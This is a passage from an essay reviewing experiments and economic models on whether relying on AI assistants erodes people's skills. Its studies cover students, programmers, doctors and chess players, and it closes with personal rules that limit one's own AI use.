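The comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Someone who doesn't care about the task may both ask for answers and skip the test problems, without one causing the other. The 37 people who ignored the assistant had no more help than the control group, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The assistant can hardly have caused this difference, so they were probably more able or more willing to try, or just lucky. All four groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems were a rough measure of skill and an even rougher one of motivation. Liu and colleagues also say that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

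To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to assign it at random. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to the newsletter Forked Lightning, students heard a maths lecture, practised with different forms of help, and then took an exam with none. Students who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse on later unaided work. Liu and colleagues report that a version that guided students instead of just answering them reduced this harm.

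### Programmers and business students

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant, and then take a quiz. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The engineers who worked alone ran into more errors, and The Decoder suggests that this helped them understand the library. InfoQ (2026) reports that people who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between answers and hints, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant.

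The assistant saved the engineers about two minutes on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who handed over the coding entirely saved some time. The rest may have found the task easier, but they learned less and didn't finish much faster. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people expect AI to make tasks faster even when it doesn't. Someone who uses AI for this reason is wrong about the immediate benefit, so rather than more patience, they need better information about how long tasks take.

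Students saved much more time in Barcaui's experiment, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025). In Rio de Janeiro, 120 business students had two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, and half of them could use ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. But the ChatGPT group had spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. The adjustment is only a rough guide, because ChatGPT itself probably led students to study less.

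The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, and nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI. Each student had prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so some of the gap may reflect how well students listened to each other's presentations. If we accept the figures, students who used AI saved 2.6 hours and lost 11 points on a surprise test, a trade that many students might like.

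### Doctors looking for polyps

A person who already has a skill might also lose it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of this among doctors in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. According to the review, the patients or the season might explain the fall, since nobody assigned the software at random.

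A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After they stopped using it, their results did not differ significantly from their starting results, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

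The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without the software while their centres were using it routinely, so they may have got used to its alerts. The Norwegian doctors worked without it for the whole final phase and could have gone back to their old habits. The experienced ones also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. But 19 doctors in one country and 13 in another are too few to settle the question. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with such software performed better later, though it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

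Even a real loss among these doctors would not be a good example of small choices that a person comes to reject, because their centres introduced the software and a patient whose polyp goes unnoticed bears most of the harm.

### Students who learned more with AI

Several experiments on students found gains. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook passage to study for an exam with rewards for good results. Some also had an AI tutor, and access to it raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student ahead of 59% of those without it. Students who could use the tutor whenever they liked did better than those who had to read on their own first.

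*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also found a gain, among about 210 undergraduates who studied a technical topic and wrote an essay about it in a limited time. Students who could use AI learned more, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They also spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed the work more. A third experiment, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (Rojas and colleagues, 2025), compared two sections of a semester-long economics course, one of which allowed AI and taught students how to use it. The results leaned in favour of AI but did not differ significantly. With only 57 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

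The results probably differ partly because people do different things with the effort they save. In a session of fixed length, a student who writes faster can read more. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Liu and colleagues' participants had no reason to care about fractions after the session, while Fischer and colleagues' students earned something by learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* similarly reports that students who place less value on learning are more likely to hand work over to AI, and warns that outside the laboratory students decide how long to spend.

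This doesn't explain everything, because the Turkish students also practised in a set session before an exam and did worse after using plain GPT-4. The task may matter too. Someone learning to solve equations needs to practise solving them, but someone learning about a new topic may do just as well with a good explanation. These experiments also don't show how common either effect is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies measure learning on a small scale, while AI companies' records cover far more people but don't show what those people learn.

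### A loss that people might accept

No experiment so far shows that people, on reflection, reject the result of using AI. Most of the participants who had the assistant in Liu and colleagues' study probably preferred each step when they took it, since they chose to ask for answers. But if the researchers had asked them beforehand whether they wanted help with the practice problems, knowing it would slightly lower their score on three problems that earned them nothing, most would surely have said yes.

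People who use AI for real work often say they trade some learning for speed. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they worked faster with AI but learned less deeply than by reading and trial and error. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite American college, students weighed the time they saved against what they wanted to learn and what they considered honest. A developer who has thought about this trade and prefers the speed isn't making a mistake, even if they would fail a quiz on their own code.

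### Chess players and a button that shows the best move

A chess experiment comes closer to showing that people reject the result, because its participants were trying to improve. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess club members. Everyone played against a computer that signalled when a position contained an excellent move but didn't identify the move. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, one of the researchers reports that players with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained in tests several weeks later.

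Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. In interviews, they said they understood that too much help would hurt their learning. This rules out pure melioration, in which a person ignores how today's choice affects later ones. Many said that using the button made training less rewarding, and players who had the button completed 24% fewer games. So it isn't obvious that they got more pleasure in exchange for learning less.

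Every group in the experiment had AI, so it shows the effect of the button, not of AI training as a whole. The players may also have had a sensible reason to press it. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app ranked players on a leaderboard partly by performance, and those with the button did better in training games. A player who cared about their ranking might have been content to learn less. The researchers believe that convenience overcame long-term goals. The interviews seem to fit that explanation better, but the published accounts don't mention asking players in advance how often they wanted to press the button.

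### Students who resolve to stop

The clearest accounts of people using AI against their own wishes come from interviews. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities. Many described using AI, feeling ashamed, deciding not to use it again, and then going back when an assignment was due. One student said, "You slowly build up a version of your life that can't exist without it." Several compared their use to an addiction, a word the interviewers had not introduced, to describe a loss of control rather than enjoyment.

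A student who decides to stop and then doesn't behaves more like a smoker who means to quit tomorrow than like someone who is happy with the trade-off. But we can't tell from 19 volunteers how common this is, and students who worry about their AI use may have been more willing to take part.

Shame is also an unreliable sign that a person rejects what they are doing. Students hid their screens from classmates and felt like cheats even in courses that allowed AI. One felt bad about asking only for an example problem, which might well have helped him learn. A student who feels ashamed because others would disapprove may still think, on reflection, that using AI was the right choice. Other students no longer saw the point of learning to program because they expected to have AI in any future job. If they are right about that, they may be giving up very little.

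Deadlines further complicate the comparison with smoking. On the night before an assignment is due, a student who refuses help may have nothing to hand in, so using AI may be the best choice left, even by their own long-run standard. If they made a mistake, they made it earlier. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) describes students who had about three weeks for an essay that took most of them a couple of days. Around half said that time pressure influenced how they used AI, and many were short of time because they had put the work off or had other things to do. Some regretted losing a chance to learn. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014) found that present bias was fairly common among students and that they partly misjudged their own self-control when setting deadlines. Such a student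 would gain more from starting earlier than from promising not to use AI, because they would either break the promise or keep it and get a bad grade.

Not all the students fit this description. One told Hamilton and colleagues that he knew he should try the work himself first, but he kept doing the same thing. The chess players had no assignment to hand in, and they still pressed the button more and more. Deadlines probably explain many broken resolutions about AI, but not all of them.

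### How to measure present bias in AI use

No published study seems to have measured present bias in people's use of AI directly. Researchers have come closer with social media. The Hamilton Project describes an experiment in which 89% of the people who were offered a tool for limiting their own screen time used it without being paid to, and people were willing to pay to keep it. This is good evidence that they wanted to restrain themselves, but they may just have disliked resisting temptation, even if their preferences never reversed. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, apply the idea that resisting temptation is unpleasant to AI in a theoretical model. In their model, access to AI can make a researcher worse off even if they never use it, because they have to keep resisting it.

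A direct test could copy the design that Augenblick and colleagues used for tedious computer tasks. On Monday, students would choose which of Friday's exercises to do with AI, and on Friday they would choose again, with chance deciding which choice counted. The researchers would fix the number of exercises and the time allowed, so that a backlog couldn't change the stakes. They could also ask students on Monday what they expected to choose on Friday. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) show that one experiment on effort can estimate both how present-biased people are and how well they foresee it.

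Students who wanted more help on Friday than on Monday, without having learned anything new, would have shown a preference reversal. Students who asked for the same help on both days might be happy to learn less in exchange for help, might be ignoring the effect on their skill, or might think a single exercise was too small to matter. To tell these apart, the researchers could show them how much students typically learn with and without help, then ask them to choose one policy for the whole term; those happy to learn less would still choose the help.

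## A worker who decides task by task whether to use AI

Most experiments on AI and skill have lasted between an hour and a few months, so they can't show what happens to someone who uses AI at work for ten years. Several researchers have instead built mathematical models of a worker who produces more by using AI but loses skill by practising less.

Two models predict that such a worker can end up less productive than before. In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), the worker foresees the loss of skill and judges that the early gains are worth it, so the choice is not a mistake by their own standards. It is a mistake in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), where the worker keeps using whatever has been working better and never considers where this leads.

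### More output now, less skill later

Caosun and Aral measure a worker's skill, S, by how much the worker produces in a year without AI. If the worker uses AI for a share u of their work, then

output = (1 − u)S + (α + cS − γu)u.

The first term is the work they still do alone, and the second is the work they do with AI. The number α is what AI contributes whoever is using it, and c measures how much the user's own judgement adds. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low c, while planning a client's strategy is the reverse. The term γu reflects diminishing returns, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. (Caosun and Aral write β for c, but β is also the usual symbol for present bias.)

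Skill follows a second equation:

change in S per year = κ[(1 − u) × full skill − S].

A worker who uses AI half the time therefore drifts towards half their full skill, at a speed set by κ. At κ = 0.3, the gap between their current skill and that level halves every 2.3 years, whether they are losing skill or regaining it.

When c, α, γ and full skill are all 1, the output equation simplifies to S + u − u². A worker at full skill produces 1 a year without AI. If they start using AI for 12.5% of their work, their output immediately rises to 1.11. As their skill drifts down to 0.875, their output falls below 1 after nearly seven years and eventually settles at 0.98. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss, which means ending up less productive than before adopting a tool, once skill has settled.

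The best share depends on how much the worker cares about the future. Suppose they discount later output at a constant rate of ρ = 0.1 a year. Each unit of extra AI use raises today's output by 1 − 2u and lowers later output by a discounted total of κ/(ρ + κ), or 0.75. The gain equals the loss when u is 12.5%, so this is the best share. At that share, the worker's discounted output over an indefinitely long career is worth 10.16, compared with 10 if they never use AI.

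### A loss the worker would choose

This worker prefers each step when they take it, and on the first day they would also choose the whole series over a career without AI. Twenty years later, when their skill is close to 0.875, they would still choose to continue. Continuing is then worth 9.84, while giving up AI is worth 9.69 because regaining the lost skill takes years.

They might still envy a colleague who never used AI and whose future output is worth 10, but that colleague didn't have the seven good years. Envy at this stage doesn't show that the plan was wrong, just as Caplin and Leahy's saver can regret having followed a consistent plan without the plan being wrong. Warning workers about skill loss won't necessarily change what they do, since this worker already knows about it.

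Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which AI leaves the worker worse off over their whole career, judged from the day of adoption at the worker's own discount rate. In their model, a worker who chooses their own usage can't fall into the trap, because they could have chosen not to use AI at all. The trap therefore requires some separation between the person who decides and the person who bears the loss.

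One possibility is that an impatient manager decides how much the worker uses AI. In the worked case, the worker gains from AI only if they use it for less than 25% of their work. A manager who expects to leave in three years, which Caosun and Aral represent by a discount rate of 0.33, would set the share at 26%, because the manager would be there for most of the gains but leave before most of the losses. The worker's career is then worth 9.97, slightly less than without AI.

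Skill may also matter to the worker in ways the firm ignores. A software engineer in a city with many employers needs to be able to code to change jobs, and may also enjoy understanding things without help. In the worked case, a firm as patient as the worker still chooses 12.5%. This leaves the worker worse off than with no AI if their private benefit from being skilled is more than a sixth of what the skill adds to output.

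These harms are real, but they come from one party deciding for another, as when Polish medical centres introduced polyp-detection software for their doctors.

### The worker as their own impatient manager

Caosun and Aral's result that workers can't trap themselves depends on constant discounting. They don't model present bias, so the calculation that follows extends their model to include it.

A present-biased worker counts the extra output from AI in full, because it arrives now, but multiplies the cost of lost skill by β, because it arrives later. If full skill is 1 and c is 1, the share they choose at each moment is

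u = (α − βκ/(ρ + κ)) / (2γ).

With β at 0.6 and the other numbers as before, this comes to 27.5%. The table compares this worker with three others. Lifetime value is discounted at 0.1 a year without present bias, so it reflects each worker's long-run standard.

| Worker | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Output in the end | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
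| Discounts at a constant rate | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Present bias, β = 0.6 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 0.92 | 9.93 |
| Ignores the effect on skill | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

The present-biased worker, like anyone whose β is below two thirds, would have been better off by their own long-run standard if they had never adopted AI. They would agree even on a day when they are using AI heavily. Almost all of the series lies in the future, so β discounts a career with AI and a career without it by the same proportion, and they still prefer the career without it.

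Like the smoker who means to quit tomorrow, the worker plans to cut back later. They want to use AI for 27.5% of their work today and 12.5% from tomorrow. Foreseeing that they won't keep to this plan doesn't change how much AI they use today, because in this version of the model a given loss of skill does the same harm however much AI they use later. But a worker who foresees breaking the plan would pay for a commitment device, since being held to 12.5% from tomorrow is worth 0.225 to them, or about twelve weeks of work at full skill.

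Deciding for the whole series of tasks at once solves the problem. A worker who has to choose one permanent share of AI use, starting today, chooses 12.5% whatever their β is. Even a worker with a β of 0.6 who treats the whole coming month as the present would choose less than 13%. Workers who decide this way keep the benefits of AI, which they would lose by giving it up entirely.

The worker's loss compared with the best policy is about 1.4 × (1 − β)² years of output, so it shrinks quickly as present bias weakens and β approaches 1. At β = 0.89, the estimate from the students who divided tedious tasks between two dates, the worker loses about six days of output over a whole career. At β = 0.66, the average that Cheung, Tymula and Wang found for rewards other than money, present bias cancels out all the benefit of having AI.

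The kind of immediate reward also matters. In experiments with money, people showed almost no present bias, and many employees who produce more aren't paid more that day. The calculation fits best if the immediate reward is something workers experience directly, such as less effort or finishing work earlier. Caosun and Aral mention workers who use AI heavily because promotions depend on this quarter's output. These workers may be responding sensibly to a real reward, in which case changing what the firm rewards would help more than a commitment device.

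### Following whatever works better today

The worker in the table's last row ignores how AI use affects skill. This is melioration, the habit that Herrnstein and colleagues studied with their money machine. Huang and Vishnoi model such a worker, who faces a stream of similar tasks, delegates some to AI, and sees how well each one turns out. The worker then delegates more if the AI's results were better than their own, and less if they were worse.

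Write s for the person's skill, a for the AI's skill and p for the share of tasks they delegate, all between 0 and 1. The model measures poor performance by the squared distance from a perfect score, so a person working alone has an error of (1 − s)². The two equations are

change in s = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − dps]

change in p = rp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, the person learns from tasks they do themselves and forgets through tasks they delegate, and d sets how strongly they forget. In the second equation, delegation grows whenever the AI's error is smaller than the person's, and r sets how fast it grows. The second equation does not include the person's future skill.

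If the person fixed the share of tasks they delegate, their skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. When delegation responds to results, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single line separates the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other.

A worker who is worse than the AI delegates more and more, but also improves through the tasks they still do alone. If they overtake the AI while they are still getting enough practice, their own results start to look better than the AI's, so they delegate less and keep improving. If delegation grows too fast, they stop improving while they are still worse than the AI.

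Suppose a person with a skill of 0.5 delegates a fifth of their tasks, and d is 2. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, they end up fully skilled, because the dividing line is then at one third of tasks delegated. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the line is at most 11%, so they end up with no skill. Yet their skill at first rises at the same rate in both cases, so an early test of their unaided work would look equally reassuring.

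A better AI therefore widens the range of starting skill levels from which people end up with no skill. They need more skill to overtake it, and its lead makes them delegate faster in the meantime. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI gets better results with it at first, but from some point on gets worse results than they would have without it. Huang and Vishnoi show that this point comes no later than when the person would have matched the AI by practising alone. Someone who starts at a skill level of 0.4 and practises alone takes about seven times as long to reach 0.8 as to reach 0.5, so a better AI can look like a good choice for much longer.

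Beginners are especially vulnerable because the line is lowest for people with little skill. But even an expert who delegates heavily enough can end up on the wrong side of it, because they lose skill while their delegation is still falling.

Overestimating AI makes this worse, because people who think the AI is better than it is act as though they had a stronger one, and more of them end up with no skill. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. They misjudged how quickly they would finish with AI, and they expected the tasks to be harder to do alone than they were.

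### Two ways to lose all skill

Caosun and Aral also describe workers splitting into a skilled group and an unskilled one. This can happen when c is well below 1, so that AI helps unskilled workers more than skilled ones. A worker who loses some skill then has more reason to use AI, and so loses more. In their example, full skill is 5, and workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill, while those who start above it become fully skilled. In their model, both paths result from the best policy for someone who looks ahead.

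The example doesn't support this. A worker with no skill who uses AI for everything produces 1.5 a year, which is worth 15 in total at the example's discount rate of 0.1. If the same worker refused AI and learned the job, the total would be 25. The equations give the dividing point of 1.67 for a worker who puts no value on future skill and maximises output at each moment. So this is an example of melioration, and the workers who lose their skill would have good reason to reject the outcome.

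Comparing what workers plan on Monday with what they choose on Friday would reveal present bias but not melioration, because a meliorating worker looks at the same results on both days. Such a worker would change their mind only if someone showed them how their skill would develop under each policy.

Huang and Vishnoi suggest building this information into the comparison by adding a penalty for lost practice to the AI's error, so that each small decision reflects the whole series. In the example with the stronger AI, a penalty of 0.21 makes the AI with a skill of 0.8 seem no better than one with a skill of 0.5, and the person ends up fully skilled.

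A person who ends up unskilled performs exactly as well as the AI, so their loss depends on how good the AI is. With an AI at 0.5, their error is 0.25 instead of the zero they could have reached. With an AI at 0.8, it is only 0.04. A better AI makes this outcome more likely but also less harmful. Huang and Vishnoi's claim that delegation always does worse in the long run depends on their assumption that a fully trained person makes no errors and the AI does. For a task on which AI is already better than any person, the model would give no performance reason to keep the skill.

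### The cost of going back

A worker who regrets relying on AI could start practising again, but they would do worse for a while first, like the player in Herrnstein and colleagues' game who tries the better option and gets low payoffs for several rounds.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models this choice in a population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing well. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, which is at most 1, while AI-assisted work has a fixed value. A population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone has lost their skill, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32, at the model's default settings. Someone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill, so colleagues see poor results and don't copy them, and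 the person may give up before they improve. The lower threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not how quickly they forget.

A temporary advantage can therefore have lasting effects. If AI is cheap for a few years and everyone adopts it, they may keep using it after the price rises above what they would have paid to start. Lambiotte compares this to the cost of switching suppliers, except that this cost grows the longer people use AI.

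Lambiotte's workers don't look ahead, but a worker who did could still have trouble going back to working without AI. Suppose someone with no skill left produces 0.6 a year with AI and could relearn at the speed in Caosun and Aral's example. For the first three years of relearning, they would produce less than with AI. But at a discount rate of 0.1, their total future output is worth 7.5 if they relearn and 6 if they stay with AI, so they should relearn.

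But they will want to start tomorrow if their β is below 0.8. Waiting a day gains them 0.6 of a day's output now and loses them 0.75 later. A naive worker with a β of 0.6 values that loss at 0.45, so they wait, and make the same calculation the next day.

### When lower output is not a mistake

A fall in productivity does not by itself show that a worker has either of these workers' problems. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) study workers who dislike effort and choose how much to exert. They find two ways a more capable AI can lower output.

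In the first, effort builds skill, and AI reduces the effort people make. At any skill level, better AI raises output or leaves it unchanged. But it also causes more people to spend time at low skill levels, so average output can fall. This is most likely for skills that fade quickly without practice, such as knowledge of a new programming library.

The second case involves no loss of skill. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 to the worker, and the effort of doing it alone leaves them 0.7 worse off. An AI tool does the whole task half the time and none of it the other half, and the worker must decide how hard to work before finding out which. Without the tool, they do the task, produce 1 and are 0.3 better off. With the tool, their effort is useful only when the tool fails, so it is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.7. They therefore make no effort, produce 0.5 on average and are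 0.5 better off. They are better off with the tool than without it, though their employer may not be, because their average output has halved.

Aouad and colleagues assume in their main model that workers think only about the present, but they also show that better AI can reduce output when workers look ahead and are fully rational. Under both their models and Caosun and Aral's, therefore, someone who measured only productivity could not tell a worker who had made a mistake from one who had made a good trade.

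### Skills that may stop mattering

All these models simplify what AI does to skill. Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces it, though they acknowledge that a programmer who delegates routine coding may lose fluency in a language but get better at designing systems or checking AI output, and that these gains could outweigh the loss. Representing AI use as a single share also ignores differences between kinds of use, although Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for answers performed worst unaided. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap among people solving logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but people chose for themselves whether to ask.

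Huang and Vishnoi leave learning from AI out of their main model but add it in an appendix. If people learn something from the work they delegate, those who delegate everything keep some skill. With an AI at 0.8 and forgetting twice as strong as learning, their skill would settle at about 0.27 instead of zero. There are still two end states, and which one a person reaches depends on where they start.

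In another appendix, the AI improves over time. The dividing line then moves while the person is learning, so someone who was on course to become fully skilled can end up with no skill, even though they did nothing differently.

In Caosun and Aral's model, improvements in AI can make a harmful level of use a good one. If α rises from 1 to 1.3 in the worked case, a worker who discounts at a constant rate uses AI for 27.5% of their work, the same share the present-biased worker chose when α was 1. But output now settles slightly above 1, so the worker has no steady-state loss.

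*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that needs workers to step in when AI fails, and treats the AI's capability and reliability separately. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs workers' skill less often. But a system that never fails also gives workers little to learn from, and the firm may involve them most when the AI usually works but sometimes doesn't. Greater capability doesn't change how often the AI fails, so a firm whose very capable system breaks down once a week can still depend on people who can do the job alone. The paper gives the example of Google, where AI generated about three quarters of new code in 2026 and engineers approved it.

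None of these models includes the possibility that a skill stops being useful, as some of the students interviewed about AI expected of programming. This possibility can be added to Caosun and Aral's worked case. If a worker who discounts at a constant rate thinks their skill has about a one in ten chance of becoming worthless each year, the best share of AI use rises from 12.5% to 20%. If they think the yearly chance is about one in four, the best share rises to around 27%, almost the same as for the worker with a β of 0.6.

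An observer who saw only how much AI these two workers used could hardly tell them apart. But if each had to set one policy for the rest of their career, the present-biased worker would cut their AI use by more than half, while the worker who expects the skill to become worthless would keep theirs the same. Whether the second worker is making a mistake depends on whether their forecast is reasonable.

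## Setting rules for one's own use of AI

Suppose an analyst who writes policy briefs decides each time whether to have an AI system write the first draft. They usually do, because a draft arrives within a minute and using AI for one brief hardly affects their skill. After a year they notice that they struggle to start a brief alone. Like the worker in the last section's model who had to choose one level of use for good, they don't want to give up AI. So the analyst replaces the case-by-case decision with the rule "I write first drafts myself."

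This is a personal rule like the abstainer's "never drink", but it is harder to apply because it allows some help and not the rest.

### What the rule has to settle

A fuller version of the rule might read:

- Line: no AI text goes into the document until I have saved a complete draft. I can ask factual questions at any time.
- Skill to keep: working out the argument and deciding what to recommend. AI can do the formatting and the references.
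- Exceptions: briefs that somebody requests and needs on the same day.
- Check: once a month I write a brief with no AI at all and record how long it takes.

Without the first item, an AI outline could grow into a draft one paragraph at a time. Factual questions remain allowed because asking for hints seems to do less harm than asking for answers, though the evidence for this is weak.

A rule that names the skill doesn't limit AI use in work the analyst doesn't care about. *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026) describes a similar boundary in a research team whose members refused to use AI to build skills or for tasks that needed their core competencies, but used it elsewhere. One member burnt out after several hours of going back and forth with AI on a tool, so some people may also need a rule about when to stop.

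A same-day request is a fairly safe exception because the analyst can't cause one by putting off work. "When I'm short of time" would be a bad exception because delay could trigger it.

The monthly check is needed because people are poor judges of how much skill they are losing. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a workplace where early gains from AI hid a decline in expert judgement that was noticed only later. But a check can miss small losses. At the rate of skill loss in Caosun and Aral's worked example, someone who uses AI for an eighth of their work loses about 3% of their skill in the first year, and someone who uses it for half loses 13%. If the analyst's times normally vary by 10% from one brief to the next, monthly checks could reveal the 13% loss but not the 3% loss.

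Kewenig and colleagues review two studies suggesting that the first draft is the right part of a task to do without AI. Students who had to come up with ideas before consulting AI gained nothing at first but improved most on a later task without it. In a study of office-type tasks, people who started without free access to AI remembered more and did better work, if they had enough time. In a third study, however, people who practised cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples made less effort, yet later wrote better letters alone than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. A new analyst who has never seen a good brief might therefore learn more by reading an AI draft first.

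### Contracts that nobody enforced

The most direct evidence on personal rules for AI comes from a Python course at an American university. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, asked all 217 students to write down their goals for the course and at least one guideline for using AI. One possible guideline was to ask AI for an explanation and an example, but not the solution, after being stuck on an error for more than 30 minutes. Students revisited their contracts after each of two supervised exams, which showed them what they could do without AI. The work counted for 1.5% of the grade, and students earned the marks whatever they wrote.

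Of the 185 students who completed the last step, 108 (58%) reported that the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Many of them had no settled approach beforehand. But some students who valued their guidelines dropped them under pressure. Padiyath and colleagues explain that students needed self-control in hundreds of separate decisions to keep to a guideline, but needed none to use AI freely.

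If so, those students had a rule on paper but were still deciding task by task. The contract may have contributed, because under its terms nobody would enforce it and students didn't have to follow it perfectly. Those terms make a lapse less discouraging, but they give students less reason to see one as a threat to the whole policy. Since every student wrote a contract and reported on their own behaviour, we can't tell whether the contracts reduced anyone's use of AI or improved their programming.

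### What people say they would keep

A person choosing a rule needs some idea of what they want to keep doing themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about nine tasks each, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, people said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They wanted AI to do the whole task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average for each area ranged from 1.5 for mental health and emotional support to 2.4 for travel.

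Learning came third highest, at 2.3, and people were less likely to refuse AI altogether for learning than for any other area. This could be worrying, since doing the work oneself matters most in learning. It is less so for the respondents who had in mind a tutor, such as a language program that adapts to their level, because a tutor leaves the practice to the student.

People who worried that automation would make their life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Going from no worry to extreme worry lowered the amount they wanted by about 0.3 points, whereas going from no trust in the AI to complete trust raised it by 1.9. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the other answers, people who thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity did not want AI to do significantly less of it. So we shouldn't assume that people will reserve for themselves the tasks that matter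 most to them unless something prompts them to think about it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. Some respondents described this arrangement, including one who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the written answers. Perhaps the others took that right for granted.

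The tasks were hypothetical, so the answers resemble plans made months before the work is due. They are useful for writing a rule, but we can't infer from them how many people would follow it when busy.

### Limits that change tomorrow

Researchers know much more about limits on phone use. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults for the experiment that produced the screen-time figures mentioned earlier. They gave a randomly chosen group an app that let them set a daily time limit for each program on their phone. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. People who reached a limit could usually ask for more time, but most had to wait 2 to 20 minutes for it or couldn't get it at all.

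Over twelve weeks, the group with limits spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Though nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. When Allcott and colleagues offered money to switch the limits off for three weeks, people wanted $4.20 on average. That is about 55 cents for each hour of use the limits prevented, so people wanted the limits but didn't value them very highly.

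Another group earned money for cutting their phone use during three of the weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used their phones 19 minutes a day less than others did. A temporary rule can therefore still have an effect after it ends, by changing a habit. An analyst who doubts they can keep a rule for life could try it for a month.

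Allcott and colleagues warn that the experiment took place early in the pandemic with volunteers, and that their surveys walked participants through setting limits. Simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect. Limits on AI at work are also harder to design. A deadline can make using AI the best choice left, as it did for some students, and no counter can track whether the person or the AI worked out an argument the way a phone tracks minutes of use.

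The delay is easier to copy. If the analyst can loosen the rule only from the next day onward, the change can't make the current brief easier, so they judge it more as they would well in advance.

A strict limit can block things people want. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested a softer limit on 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Participants watched videos through three versions of an app, for a week each. The Explore version opened with recommendations, the Focus version opened with a search box, and the Switch version let people change freely between the two. The table shows their median ratings of the app on a scale from 1 to 7.

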